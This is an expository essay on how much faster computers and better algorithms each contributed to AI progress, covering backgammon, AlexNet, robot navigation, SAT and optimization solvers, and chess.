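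Part of the trend could be due to luck with the dice, because each match was short, or to the change in opponents. Some of the progress came from human knowledge. Version 0.0, which started with only the positions of the pieces, played about as well as the best earlier programs. Version 1.0 clearly surpassed them after Tesauro added features that experts consider important, such as the strength of a blockade.

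A test on 800 fixed backgammon positions helps separate the effect of network size from that of lookahead. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, written in the mid-1990s, Tesauro and Galperin (2025) measured how many points a program loses per move compared with the best available move. A network with 10 hidden units lost 0.0152 points and one with 80 lost 0.0120, so eight times as many units reduced the loss by 21%. Looking two plies ahead with the larger network reduced it by another 30%, to 0.0084.

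Backgammon programs, like later Go programs, gained more from rollouts, which evaluate a move by simulating games that follow it. Two good moves often differ by only 0.01 points, and detecting so small a difference takes about 10,000 games per move. With 20 legal moves and 25 to 30 further decisions in each game, choosing one real move requires five to six million simulated decisions. Tesauro and Galperin reduced this to about a million by dropping moves that were clearly worse than the best one or practically equal to it.

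One workstation was far too slow, so Tesauro and Galperin used 32 processors of an IBM supercomputer, each capable of about 100 million FLOP per second. They also stopped each simulated game after a few moves and had the network score the position. At 18 seconds per move, this lowered the loss from 0.0120 to 0.0027 points. They estimate that the best human players lose 0.005 to 0.006. The same large network had supplied the reference scores, which probably makes this result look better than it is, but the network with 10 hidden units also reached 0.0043 at nine seconds per move.

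The training took a lot of computation for its time. A network with 198 inputs, 80 hidden units and four outputs has about 16,000 weights. Over 1.5 million games of 50 to 60 moves, the program scored about 1.6 billion positions, which took roughly 50 trillion FLOP, or 20 times as much as training LeNet-5. Most of that computation went into choosing moves rather than correcting weights.

Tesauro thought the dice made backgammon unusually suitable for this kind of learning, because they force the program to explore a wide variety of positions and help bring every game to an end. Small changes in a backgammon position also tend to change the chance of winning only slightly, which makes the evaluation function easier to learn than in chess.

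### Why researchers preferred support vector machines

By the late 1990s, most machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation. LeCun recalls in the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* that colleagues mocked neural networks and that he stopped working on them between 1996 and 2002. The LeNet-5 paper nevertheless appeared in that period.

Many researchers had moved to support vector machines, which sort examples into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. To classify a new image, a support vector machine measures how similar the image is to certain training examples, called support vectors, and takes a weighted sum of the results. Using the right measure of similarity, or kernel, has the same effect as giving the program a huge number of combinations of pixels as inputs, but the program doesn't have to calculate those combinations.

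The method had practical advantages. Finding the widest gap is a problem with a single best solution, so repeating the training gives the same result. A neural network's result depends on its random starting weights, and its designer must choose the number of layers, their sizes and how fast the weights change. Many researchers also worried that backpropagation would get stuck in a local optimum, a set of weights that no small change improves although much better sets exist. LeCun and colleagues considered this a minor problem in practice but could not explain why.

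Support vector machines were also accurate. On the digits LeCun's group used, a standard one reached 1.1% error and a modified version reached 0.8%, the same as LeNet-5 trained with distorted images. The standard version had no built-in knowledge of images, so it would have done equally well if someone had shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way.

A standard support vector machine needed 14 million multiplications and additions to read one digit, compared with about 400,000 for the neural network LeNet-5. A compressed version of the support vector machine needed 650,000. Training a support vector machine also becomes harder as the collection grows, because it depends on comparisons between pairs of examples, and 60,000 examples form 1.8 billion pairs. The computation for one backpropagation pass grows only in proportion to the number of examples. LeCun and colleagues predicted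 that the advantage of neural networks would become more striking as collections grew.

In the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton argues that support vector machines could never have produced much progress in vision or speech. They learn only one layer of weights on top of fixed features, while a deep network can learn several layers of features, each built from the one below. Hinton recommends support vector machines for noisy data with fewer than about 100 inputs and a simple structure.

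Hinton also describes a 1995 bet between Larry Jackel, who headed LeCun's department at Bell Laboratories, and Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand theoretically why large neural networks worked well. Vapnik bet that they would not, and also that nobody would be using such networks by 2005. Hinton thinks both were wrong, because the obstacle was the size of computers and data sets, not a lack of theory.

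Preferring support vector machines to neural networks was reasonable given the data and computers of 2000. On collections of tens of thousands of images, support vector machines were about as accurate as the best neural networks and easier to use. The advantages of neural networks that Hinton describes appeared on larger collections, which few researchers had and which would have taken months to train on.

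### Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 network

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network with modern software. The original images were probably lost, so he took 7,291 training digits and 2,007 test digits from the collection used for LeNet-5 and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels.

Training took about 90 seconds on the main processor of a MacBook Air laptop instead of three days, making it about 3,000 times as fast, although the laptop averaged only some 700 million FLOP per second, far below its capacity. The program ran more slowly on an A100, one of Nvidia's most powerful graphics processors at the time, because the network was tiny and updated its weights after every image. Karpathy estimated that a version with large batches could run another 100 times faster.

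With nearly the original method, the network misread 4.1% of the test digits. Karpathy then added later ideas one after another, and separately tried a larger training set:

| Version | Training images | Passes | Test error | Misread digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 7,291 | 23 | 4.09% | 82 |
| Modern error measure | 7,291 | 23 | 4.38% | 87 |
| Modern rule for changing weights | 7,291 | 23 | 3.59% | 72 |
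| Randomly shifted images | 7,291 | 60 | 2.19% | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 80 | 1.59% | 32 |
| 1989 method, more data | 50,000 | 100 | 2.74% | 54 |
| Later ideas and more data | 50,000 | not given | 1.25% | 24 |

Each of the first five rows keeps the changes from the rows above it. Dropout randomly switches off some units during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one unit. Karpathy found that rectified units, which replace the S-shaped curve with a simpler function, did not help much on their own in such a small network.

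The later ideas removed about 60% of the errors, and more data removed about a third. Differences of about ten digits could be due to chance. The starting network and its test also favoured new methods, because researchers had spent decades learning what works on these digits.

Both improvements would have required more computing time in 1989. The later ideas needed 80 passes instead of 23, which would have taken the Sun workstation over ten days. A hundred passes through 50,000 images would have taken about three months. Each unsuccessful attempt would also have taken several days in 1989, while Karpathy could test an idea in a few minutes. Once the simple improvements were used up, Karpathy expected further progress to require a larger network, and so a larger computer.

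### The move to graphics processors

Single processors improved more slowly after 2004, but manufacturers kept adding arithmetic units to graphics processors. Graphics processors were at first hard to use for other work, because programmers had to write each calculation as instructions for drawing an image.

In 2004, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung used a graphics card to run a neural network that detected text in images. The network ran about 20 times as fast as it did on an ordinary processor, but they did not use the card to train it.

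Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard of Microsoft trained convolutional networks on a graphics card in 2006. The card was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as a straightforward program on an ordinary processor. They also sped up the processor program by 2.4 to 3.0 times by rearranging the convolutions into large matrix multiplications. The graphics card was less than twice as fast as this improved program. Reported speedups therefore depend heavily on how well the program used for comparison is optimized.

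Nvidia's tools for general-purpose computing, released around 2007, made graphics cards much easier to program. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford reported training neural networks on these cards up to 70 times as fast as on a dual-core processor. A network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks. Hinton's group worked on a similar scale. *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, an announcement for a talk by Hinton, describes two systems that learn about 100 million parameters in a few days on graphics processors.

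These large networks used a form of pre-training that Hinton had helped introduce in 2006. The program first trains one layer at a time to model unlabelled data, then applies backpropagation to the whole network. Many researchers thought that deep networks would not learn without pre-training.

Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland showed in 2010 that pre-training was not necessary. They trained plain, fully connected networks by ordinary backpropagation on the digits LeCun's group had used. Their largest network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and they distorted the training images differently for each pass. It misread 0.35% of the test digits. In LeCun's 1998 comparison, the best fully connected network trained with distorted images misread 2.45%, and one that read digits with their slant removed misread 1.6%.

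A graphics card made the training about 40 times as fast. The best network took almost five days to train, so it would have taken about six months without the card. By the formula above, a single pass through the 60,000 images took 4.4 trillion FLOP, almost twice as much as the entire training of LeNet-5. The learning method was essentially that of the 1980s. Cireșan's group had improved the distortions, but the experiment is still strong evidence that the small size of earlier networks had limited their accuracy.

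### AlexNet

Digits are small and come in only ten kinds, so ImageNet, a collection of photographs, was a harder test. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had started it a few years before, paying people over the internet to label the images. ImageNet's yearly competition provided 1.2 million training photographs of 1,000 kinds of objects. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and the judges counted an error if none was right.

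Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet competition in 2012 with a network now called AlexNet. According to *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, a set of Hinton's slides from about 2015, its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the next best team. The other leading teams used complicated systems with many hand-designed parts.

AlexNet is a convolutional network with seven hidden layers and about 60 million weights. It was too large for the memory of one graphics card, so Krizhevsky divided it between two GTX 580 cards with three gigabytes each. Training took five to six days for about 90 passes. The cost formula gives a comparison with the two digit readers:

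| Network | Connections | Images processed | Training compute in FLOP | Training time | Average FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 digit reader | 64,000 | 168,000 | 64 billion | 3 days | 250,000 |
| LeNet-5 (1998) | 345,000 | 1.2 million | 2.5 trillion | 2–3 days | 10–14 million |
| AlexNet (2012) | about 700 million | 108 million | 450,000 trillion | 5–6 days | about 1 trillion |

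All three training runs took a few days, about as long as researchers are willing to wait for one experiment, but the amount of computation they could do in that time grew. AlexNet used about 180,000 times as much computation as LeNet-5, and the 1998 processor would have needed over a thousand years to train AlexNet.

The average training speed rose about 80,000-fold in 14 years, doubling roughly every ten months. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards had a theoretical maximum speed about 8,000 times that of the 1998 processor, which could perform up to 400 million FLOP per second. The remaining factor of about ten came from better use of the hardware. LeNet-5 used only about 3% of its processor's maximum, while Krizhevsky's carefully written program reached about 30% of the cards' maximum.

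### What else had changed

In the 2015 slides, Hinton writes of backpropagation that "we all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed" and lists four reasons:

1. The collections of labelled data were thousands of times too small.
2. Computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers set the starting weights badly.
4. They used the wrong function in each unit.

Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of each unit's activation function at every layer. The standard S-shaped curve has a slope of at most a quarter, so ten layers can shrink the signal by a factor of a million. Starting weights that are too small shrink it further, and the lower layers then hardly learn. One remedy is to set the size of the starting weights according to the number of inputs to each unit, which LeCun's group already did in 1989.

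A rectified unit outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Its slope is 1 for every positive sum, so the error passes through without shrinking. Krizhevsky and his colleagues found, in a test on small photographs, that a network with rectified units reached a given training error six times as fast as one with S-shaped curves. This speedup is equivalent to several years of hardware progress and requires changing only a line or two of code.

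Dropout mattered because AlexNet had 60 million weights and was trained on only 1.2 million labelled images, so it could easily have memorized them. Pre-training was a temporary aid. In 2009 it helped Hinton's group lower the error in recognizing speech sounds from 24.4% to 23.0%, but the 2015 slides recommend it only when labelled data is scarce compared with the number of weights.

*Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, contains an earlier version of the list with smaller numbers, in which computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. The later list describes 1986 and the earlier one the 1990s, which explains part of the difference. An even earlier slide, *What is wrong with back-propagation?*, lists the problems as the need for labelled data, slow learning in deep networks and poor local optima. Hinton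 put most of the blame on slow computers and small datasets only after networks had succeeded on a large scale.

The figures for the two image networks roughly support Hinton's estimate for computers, since AlexNet's training ran four million times as fast as that of the 1989 digit reader. AlexNet had only 165 times as many training images, though each contained several hundred times as much information. These ratios show how much computing and data AlexNet used, which may be more than it needed. Nobody could have trained AlexNet on the computers of 1989, with or without rectified units. On the two graphics cards of 2012, a network with poor starting weights and S-shaped curves would have learned more slowly and probably made more errors, but Cireșan's results suggest it could still have learned a great deal.

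## Robot vision and navigation

Unlike a chess program or a network in training, a moving robot has only a fraction of a second for each calculation, because a later result describes a place the robot has already left. A vehicle that travels at v metres per second and brakes at a metres per second squared needs

v × t + v² / (2a)

metres to stop for an obstacle, where t is the time its computer takes to detect it. Suppose the sensors reach 22 metres and the vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, braking takes 12.5 metres, which leaves 0.95 seconds for computation. At 13 metres per second, braking takes 21.1 metres and leaves less than 0.07 seconds. Driving 30% faster therefore requires a computer about 14 times as fast, or a program that needs a fourteenth as many instructions. Until faster computers arrive, designers can only slow the robot down or use a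 cruder method.

### Moravec's ladder

Moravec summed up thirty years of computer vision as a ladder, in which each tenfold increase in speed makes a new kind of task possible in real time:

| MIPS | Task | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tracking a white line or spot on a mottled background | none named |
| 10 | following complex grey patches | smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
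| 100 | following less predictable features, such as roads | long trips by the Navlab vehicles of Carnegie Mellon University |
| 1,000 | coarse three-dimensional awareness of the surroundings | several stereo vision programs, including Moravec's own |
| 10,000 | finding three-dimensional objects in clutter | programs that pick parts out of a bin |

The lower levels of computing power are based on machines that worked in the field, while the top level, 10,000 MIPS, is calculated from bin-picking programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS. That is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS computer would carry out in 3.6 seconds. The 1,000-MIPS level matches Moravec's estimate for the human retina.

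The examples differ in method as well as speed. Moravec notes that the best 1-MIPS programs were finely hand-crafted, while programs at 100 MIPS had so many parameters that learning set them better than a programmer could. The examples therefore show what people had achieved at each speed with the methods of the time, and a better method can allow a computer one or two levels slower to do the same task.

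### Driving with ALVINN

Carnegie Mellon's first Navlab was a converted Chevrolet van full of computers. One of them, the Warp, had ten parallel processors and made over 100 million calculations a second, but the van had reached only about one mile per hour when Tech Monitor described it.

In 1988 Dean Pomerleau tried a neural network instead of hand-written vision software. *ALVINN* describes his network, which took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser image from a laser range finder, and produced a steering direction. He trained it by backpropagation on 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. Running on an ordinary Sun computer on board, the network drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. A hand-written program had recently reached one metre per second on the same path, but it ran on the Warp. Training the network took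 half an hour, while the hand-written software had taken many months to develop.

Two years later ALVINN drove at 20 miles per hour, or nine metres per second, which was the van's top speed and more than twice as fast as any other program had driven it using sensors. By then the van had lost its supercomputer. Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, explains that three Sun-4 workstations had replaced the Warp, which was one reason to simplify the network. Tests had also shown that much of it was unnecessary:

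| | 1988 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,217 | 960 |
| Hidden units | 29 | 5 |
| Outputs | 46 | 30 |
| Connections | 36,627 | 4,950 |

With two operations per connection, the smaller network needs about 10,000 operations per image. At 25 images a second, that is 250,000 FLOP per second, the same rate that LeCun's group got from a Sun-4 when training its 1989 digit reader. The larger network would have needed seven times as much. ALVINN thus became faster partly because workstations had improved and partly because Pomerleau found that a network with five hidden units could steer a van.

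The smaller network could also learn while a person drove. For each camera image, the program used the driver's steering direction as the correct answer. Because a good driver stays in the middle of the road, the program also shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more in which the van appeared to be off course, and calculated how to steer back. For each new camera image, it replaced 15 of the 200 examples in memory with new ones and trained once on the whole set. About 50 rounds were enough, which took five minutes. By the formula for backpropagation's compute, this training took roughly 300 million FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of what the digit reader needed.

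Such a small network learned whatever feature best predicted the steering. On one poorly defined dirt road, it relied on a ditch on the right. When the van drove back the other way, with the ditch on its left, the van swerved from side to side.

### Across the United States in 1995

ALVINN's test drives in 1990 covered half a mile at most. Jochem, Pomerleau and colleagues (1995), in *PANS*, write that vehicles and computers capable of long tests had been too expensive or inconvenient. They built a portable system that fit any passenger car, and it steered for over 6,000 miles in six months. According to Jalopnik, the system ran off the car's cigarette lighter. Earlier equipment had needed a 5,000-watt generator.

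Pomerleau had also abandoned ALVINN for a simpler program, RALPH, which he wrote in a few months in early 1995. *RALPH* (Pomerleau 1995) divides steering into three steps: sampling the camera image, determining how the road curves, and finding how far the car is from the centre of its lane. The last two results together give the steering command.

In July 1995 Pomerleau and the doctoral student Todd Jochem took a Pontiac minivan, Navlab 5, from Pittsburgh to San Diego. *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering* (Pomerleau and Jochem, 1996) gives the distance as 2,850 miles. The RALPH vision system steered for about 98% of it, and the researchers steered for the other 57 miles or so. They also worked the throttle and brake throughout, according to the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*.

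Later that year, a German test car, VaMP, drove more than 1,600 kilometres with its computers controlling speed as well as steering. According to Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, the drive followed a switch to processors with about ten times as much computing power per chip. The role of hardware is clearer here than in the American drive, where the computer had become smaller but the program had also become simpler.

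### Particle filters

Indoor robots often have a map but must work out their position on it. Counting wheel turns gives the distance travelled, but wheels slip and the errors add up. The robot can correct these errors by comparing its sensor readings with the map, but many places look alike. The Kalman filter, the standard method, introduced in 1960, represents the position with a single bell-shaped curve, so it can track only one possible position at a time. Programs in the mid-1990s instead divided the map into a fine grid and calculated a probability for every cell, which took a lot of memory and time.

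A particle filter replaces the grid with a set of random guesses, called particles:

1. The program starts with N guesses of the robot's position and direction. If it has no information, it spreads them over the whole map.
2. When the robot moves, the program moves every guess by the same amount, plus a small random error to allow for slipping wheels.
3. It takes a sensor reading and gives each guess a weight, the probability of getting that reading at that place.
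4. It draws N new guesses from the old ones, with chances proportional to their weights, and returns to step 2. Likely guesses usually produce several copies, and unlikely ones tend to disappear.

Take a ring-shaped corridor 100 metres long with two doors, each two metres wide, at 20 and 50 metres. The robot's sensor reports a door with a probability of 90% when there is one and 5% when there isn't. The robot reports a door, drives 30 metres and reports a door again. If its wheels do not slip, a large set of guesses changes like this:

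| Location of guesses | At the start | After the first report | After the second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door at 20 metres | 2% | 21% | 4% |
| Door at 50 metres | 2% | 21% | 80% |
| Elsewhere | 96% | 57% | 16% |

After the first report, the robot could be at either door, so the program keeps both possibilities. Only a robot that started at the first door would find another door 30 metres further on.

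The error from using a limited number of random guesses, N, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, while the computation grows in proportion to N, so halving the error takes four times as much computation. For a robot, the time limit adds a second kind of error. In *Monte Carlo Localization*, Fox, Burgard and colleagues (1999) ran the method on recorded sensor data at the speed at which the data had originally arrived. Accuracy was best with 1,000 to 5,000 guesses. With fewer, the approximation was too rough, and with more, the program fell behind and had to skip sensor readings. On a faster computer, the best number of guesses is higher.

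To match the particle filter's accuracy, the grid method needed cells four centimetres wide, but the group's best computers were too slow for cells smaller than eight centimetres. Halving the width gives four times as many cells, or eight times if the program also doubles its resolution for direction. At the rate single processors were then improving, they would have been fast enough for four-centimetre cells in three to five years. Even with 20-centimetre cells, the grid method took up to 120 seconds to process one laser or sonar scan when the robot did not know its position, while the particle filter took under three seconds. A robot moving at 1.6 metres per second covers almost 200 metres in 120 seconds.

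Minerva, a robot guide at a Smithsonian museum, moved at up to that speed and located itself with a camera pointed at the ceiling. On a recorded path of 700 metres, the particle filter kept track of the robot, while the grid program quickly lost it. Fox and colleagues checked that the grid program would have succeeded with unlimited computing power, so it failed only because it was too slow. *Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots* (Dellaert, Fox and colleagues, 1999) likewise reported that the particle filter was faster and more accurate than grids and used less memory.

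Unlike grids, particle filters can fail when no guess lies near the true position, because weighting and copying cannot create one there. Fox and colleagues therefore added a few random guesses at every step. The ordinary version still did poorly in some situations, so Thrun, Fox and colleagues later changed the algorithm in *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*.

The idea was almost thirty years old. Fox and colleagues trace it to a 1970 paper on forecasting and filtering, and researchers in target tracking, statistics and computer vision rediscovered it independently in the 1990s. A 1-MIPS computer could have processed only ten guesses in the time a 500-MIPS computer of 1998 took to process 5,000, and ten is too few to be useful.

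Markov chain Monte Carlo is a similar case in statistics. The method takes a long random walk through the possible values of a model's unknown quantities, visiting each value in proportion to its probability. Physicists published it in 1953, but most statisticians took it up only after 1990, when they had desktop computers that could run many thousands of steps for a single analysis.

### Viola and Jones's face detector

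Some of the gains in speed came from algorithms. *Rapid Object Detection Using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) described a face detector that processed 15 images a second. The journal version, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004), reports that the computer was an ordinary 700-megahertz Pentium III and the images were 384 by 288 pixels. On that computer, the detector was about 15 times as fast as Rowley, Baluja and Kanade's, the fastest of the well-tested earlier detectors, and about 600 times as fast as Schneiderman and Kanade's.

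A detector has to examine hundreds of thousands of square windows to cover every position in the image at many sizes. Viola and Jones reduced the computation needed for each window in two ways.

The first was to use very simple features. Each one compares the total brightness of neighbouring rectangles, such as the eyes and the usually lighter cheeks below them. The program begins by computing a table, the integral image, that holds for each pixel the sum of all pixels above it and to its left. The sum over any rectangle is then

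bottom right + top left − top right − bottom left

using the table's entries at the four corners. This takes four look-ups whether the rectangle covers ten pixels or ten thousand, so the program does not need to make smaller copies of the image to find larger faces. On the Pentium III, making those copies would have taken about as long as the entire detection.

The second was to reject most windows early. The detector has 38 stages and 6,060 features, but the first stage uses only two features and rejects about half of the windows without a face. The second stage uses ten and rejects 80% of those it receives. An average window therefore needs 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 features in these two stages, and few windows get much further. On test photographs, the whole detector averaged eight features, or 270 processor instructions, per window.

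Accuracy stayed about the same. On a standard test with 507 faces, Viola and Jones's detector found 88.4% of the faces with 31 false alarms allowed, compared with 86.0% for the older Rowley detector. With only ten false alarms allowed, the Rowley detector found 83.2% and Viola and Jones's found 76.1%.

Single processors sped up more slowly after 2004, so the older detector would not have run at 15 images a second on one processor until after 2010. The new detector also ran at two images a second on a 200-MIPS chip for small devices. On Moravec's ladder, finding objects in clutter takes 10,000 MIPS, although upright faces seen from the front are easier to find than parts lying in a bin.

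The detector still depended on fast computers for its training. The learning algorithm selects each feature from 160,000 possible rectangle features, and with 20,000 training examples there are 3.2 billion combinations of feature and threshold. Training the full detector took weeks on a 466-megahertz workstation and would have taken years on a 10-MIPS computer of 1990. Viola and Jones reduced the work per image partly by doing far more work in advance, as Tesauro had done for backgammon.

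### The DARPA Grand Challenges

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself 142 miles through the Mojave Desert within ten hours. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) reports that 15 vehicles started and none completed more than 5% of the course, about seven miles. In October 2005 DARPA repeated the race in the same desert with a $2 million prize, and five of the 23 vehicles that started finished. Stanford's entry, a Volkswagen Touareg called Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

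Stanley carried six computers with Pentium M processors, which were made for laptops. *PopSci's Darpa Grand Challenge Preview* (Popular Science, 2005) reported that the team wanted several copies of every necessary program in case something failed. During the race, three computers ran the driving software, one of which was reserved for video. A fourth recorded data, and two were idle.

Single processors were improving by about 19% a year, so they gained only about a third in the 19 months between the races. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically cover the course, so Stanford treated the race as a software problem. In December 2004, a safety driver had to take over from Stanley about once a mile. By July 2005, this had fallen to once every 20 miles, and the last 418 test miles before the qualifying event were free of failures.

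One improvement stopped the car's software from detecting obstacles that did not exist. Five lasers scanned the ground ahead, and the software marked an obstacle wherever two nearby points differed in height by more than 15 centimetres. But a half-degree error in the estimate of the car's tilt makes a point 30 metres away appear 26 centimetres too high or too low. The software therefore marked 12.6% of drivable ground as blocked, which could force the car off the road. Positioning equipment accurate enough to prevent these errors sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

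Thrun and colleagues noticed that the error grew with the time between the two measurements. They made the software mark an obstacle only if the height difference was too large to be explained by the expected error. A person drove the car over clear ground, and a learning program set the parameters by treating everything under the wheels as drivable. False obstacles fell to 0.002% of drivable ground. The new test needed only two stored measurements per map cell, so it did not require a faster computer.

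Another program helped Stanley detect drivable ground further ahead. The lasers detected obstacles up to about 22 metres away, which was enough for driving at 25 miles per hour, but the team expected to need 35. The program learned the colour of ground the lasers had just identified as drivable, then looked for the same colour up to 70 metres ahead in the camera image. If it found no clear path extending 40 metres ahead, the car slowed to 25 miles per hour. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without this program Stanley would have taken about 11 minutes longer and might have lost to Sandstorm, one of Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles.

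Four other teams also finished, so Stanford's methods cannot account for the whole change. More teams entered than in 2004, and all of them could learn from that year's failures and had another year and a half to test. The two courses also differed, so the results do not measure progress exactly. Still, the small gain in processor speed and Stanley's idle computers suggest a hardware overhang in 2004, when computers were already fast enough for the task but the software was missing.

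Stanley could not have handled moving traffic, but the desert course had none. In 2007 Carnegie Mellon's Boss won DARPA's Urban Challenge, which required vehicles to drive among other moving vehicles. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities.

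## Measuring the shares of hardware and software

Researchers can separate the effects of faster computers and better programs by running an old program on a new computer and a new program on an old computer. Such experiments are rare because old programs are hard to find and often fail to start on modern systems. Researchers have done them for logic problems, optimization and chess. In other fields, they have estimated the two contributions statistically from records of past performance.

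### Logic solvers on a 1999 and a 2019 computer

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) made the swap for the satisfiability problem, or SAT, in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", whose variables can each be true or false. A solver must find values that make every clause true, or prove that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, and AI researchers use them for planning.

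The standard solver of the early 1990s guesses a value for one variable, fills in any values that this forces, and guesses again. When a clause fails, it goes back and changes its last guess. This method can repeat the same mistake many times. Suppose A and Z cannot both be true, but the contradiction shows up only several steps after the solver has set both. If the solver sets 20 unrelated variables between A and Z, it may run into the same contradiction for each of their 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. Solvers with clause learning, which became standard in the late 1990s, trace the contradiction back to its causes and add a clause, "not A or not Z", that rules it out for the rest of the search.

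The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written solvers of both types in a uniform style, so they differ mainly in method. Of 200 test problems, the solver without clause learning solved 6 on a computer from 1999 and 4 on one from 2019. The solver with clause learning solved 31 on the 1999 computer and 98 on the 2019 one. Twenty years of hardware progress therefore did not help the older method on its own, although it went from 4 problems to 45 when a second program simplified the formulas first.

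For the main comparison, Fichte and colleagues chose three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019. The old computer had a 467-megahertz Pentium III processor, and the new one an Intel Xeon that ran at up to 3 gigahertz. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per problem. The table gives the number of problems solved, out of 200:

| Solver | Year | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
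|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The best new solver on the old computer solved 106 problems, while the best old solver on the new computer solved 93. If we count every problem that at least one of the three solvers in a group solved, both combinations solved 124.

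Grasp solved only three more problems on hardware twenty years newer. It already learned clauses, so a lack of clause learning cannot explain the small gain. SAT problems can get harder so quickly with size that faster hardware helps little. If each extra variable doubles the search, a computer 32 times as fast can handle only five more variables. But siege solved two and a half times as many of the same problems on the new computer as on the old one, so the details of the program must matter too. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 solver competition, did worse than the other two new solvers on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its data structures and tuning depend on modern hardware.

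The choice of problems probably favoured the new solvers, because the problems came from 2009 and 2012 competitions and developers had often used this collection to tune their programs. The test also put hardware at a disadvantage, because every solver ran on a single core and left the new computer's other cores idle.

### Why the shares depend on the order

The best results in the four combinations are 73 (old solver, old computer), 93 (old solver, new computer), 106 (new solver, old computer) and 195 (both new). Together, hardware and software added 122 problems. How many of them hardware added depends on which change comes first:

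| Order of changes | Added by hardware | Added by software | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computer, then new solver | 20 | 102 | 16% |
| New solver, then new computer | 89 | 33 | 73% |

Both calculations are correct. They differ because the new computer is worth more to a new solver than to an old one.

When two improvements multiply each other, the share of the gain credited to each depends on which comes first. If a better program and a better computer each make a calculation ten times as fast, together they make it 100 times as fast. The first change raises the speed from 1 to 10, a gain of 9, and the second raises it from 10 to 100, a gain of 90. Counting factors of ten instead gives each change half the credit in either order.

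In the SAT results, the new computer multiplied the number of solved problems by 1.27 with the old solvers and by 1.84 with the new ones. Even on a logarithmic scale, hardware's share is therefore 25% if the computer is upgraded first and 62% if the solvers are. Averaging the two orders in the table gives 45%, but averaging is only a convention.

Measuring the shares requires a more specific question, such as how many fewer problems would have been solved without each improvement. If computers had stopped improving in 1999, the best solver of 2019 would have solved 89 fewer problems. If solvers had stopped improving in 2003, the new computer would have solved 102 fewer. These losses add up to 191, more than the total gain of 122, because many problems needed both improvements.

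### Linear and integer programming

In optimization, researchers usually measure the time needed to solve the same problem, so they can express the contributions of hardware and software as speedups. A linear program is a problem of finding the best plan under a set of limits, such as the most profitable mix of products that a factory can make with its machines and materials. An integer program is much harder to solve because some of the quantities, such as the number of trucks to send, must be whole numbers.

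Robert Bixby, who wrote the widely used solver CPLEX, estimated that between 1988 and 2004 better algorithms made linear programming about 3,300 times as fast and better computers another 1,600 times. A problem that would have taken two months in 1988 thus took about a second. In *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*, published in 2022, Thorsten Koch and colleagues made a similar comparison for the next two decades:

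| Problem | Period | Speedup from hardware | Speedup from software | Hardware's share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 1988–2004 | 1,600 | 3,300 | 48% |
| Linear programs | 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 | 58% |
| Integer programs | 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 | 43% |

The later figures are averages over problems that varied widely. Koch and colleagues also warn that the figures understate the progress in software, because new solvers finish in seconds many problems that the old ones cannot solve in any reasonable time, which leaves no old running time to compare with.

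Katja Grace reached a similar result in a wider survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2013. It covered SAT solving, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning. Much of the data was noisy, but Grace found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, which puts hardware's share at between a half and two thirds.

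### Chess programs on old and new computers

A tester can easily adjust a chess program's speed by limiting the number of positions it examines. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) used this to measure this overhang in chess, the time between home computers becoming fast enough to play at Garry Kasparov's level and programs doing so.

The program was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest of the late 2010s. In 2020, Hippke first concluded that it would have matched Kasparov on a 100-megahertz home computer of 1994. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) moved the date to 1997, after Hippke replaced general speed ratings for old processors with measurements of how fast Stockfish runs on them. The programs people actually had on home computers reached that level only around 2006, so the overhang lasted about ten years.

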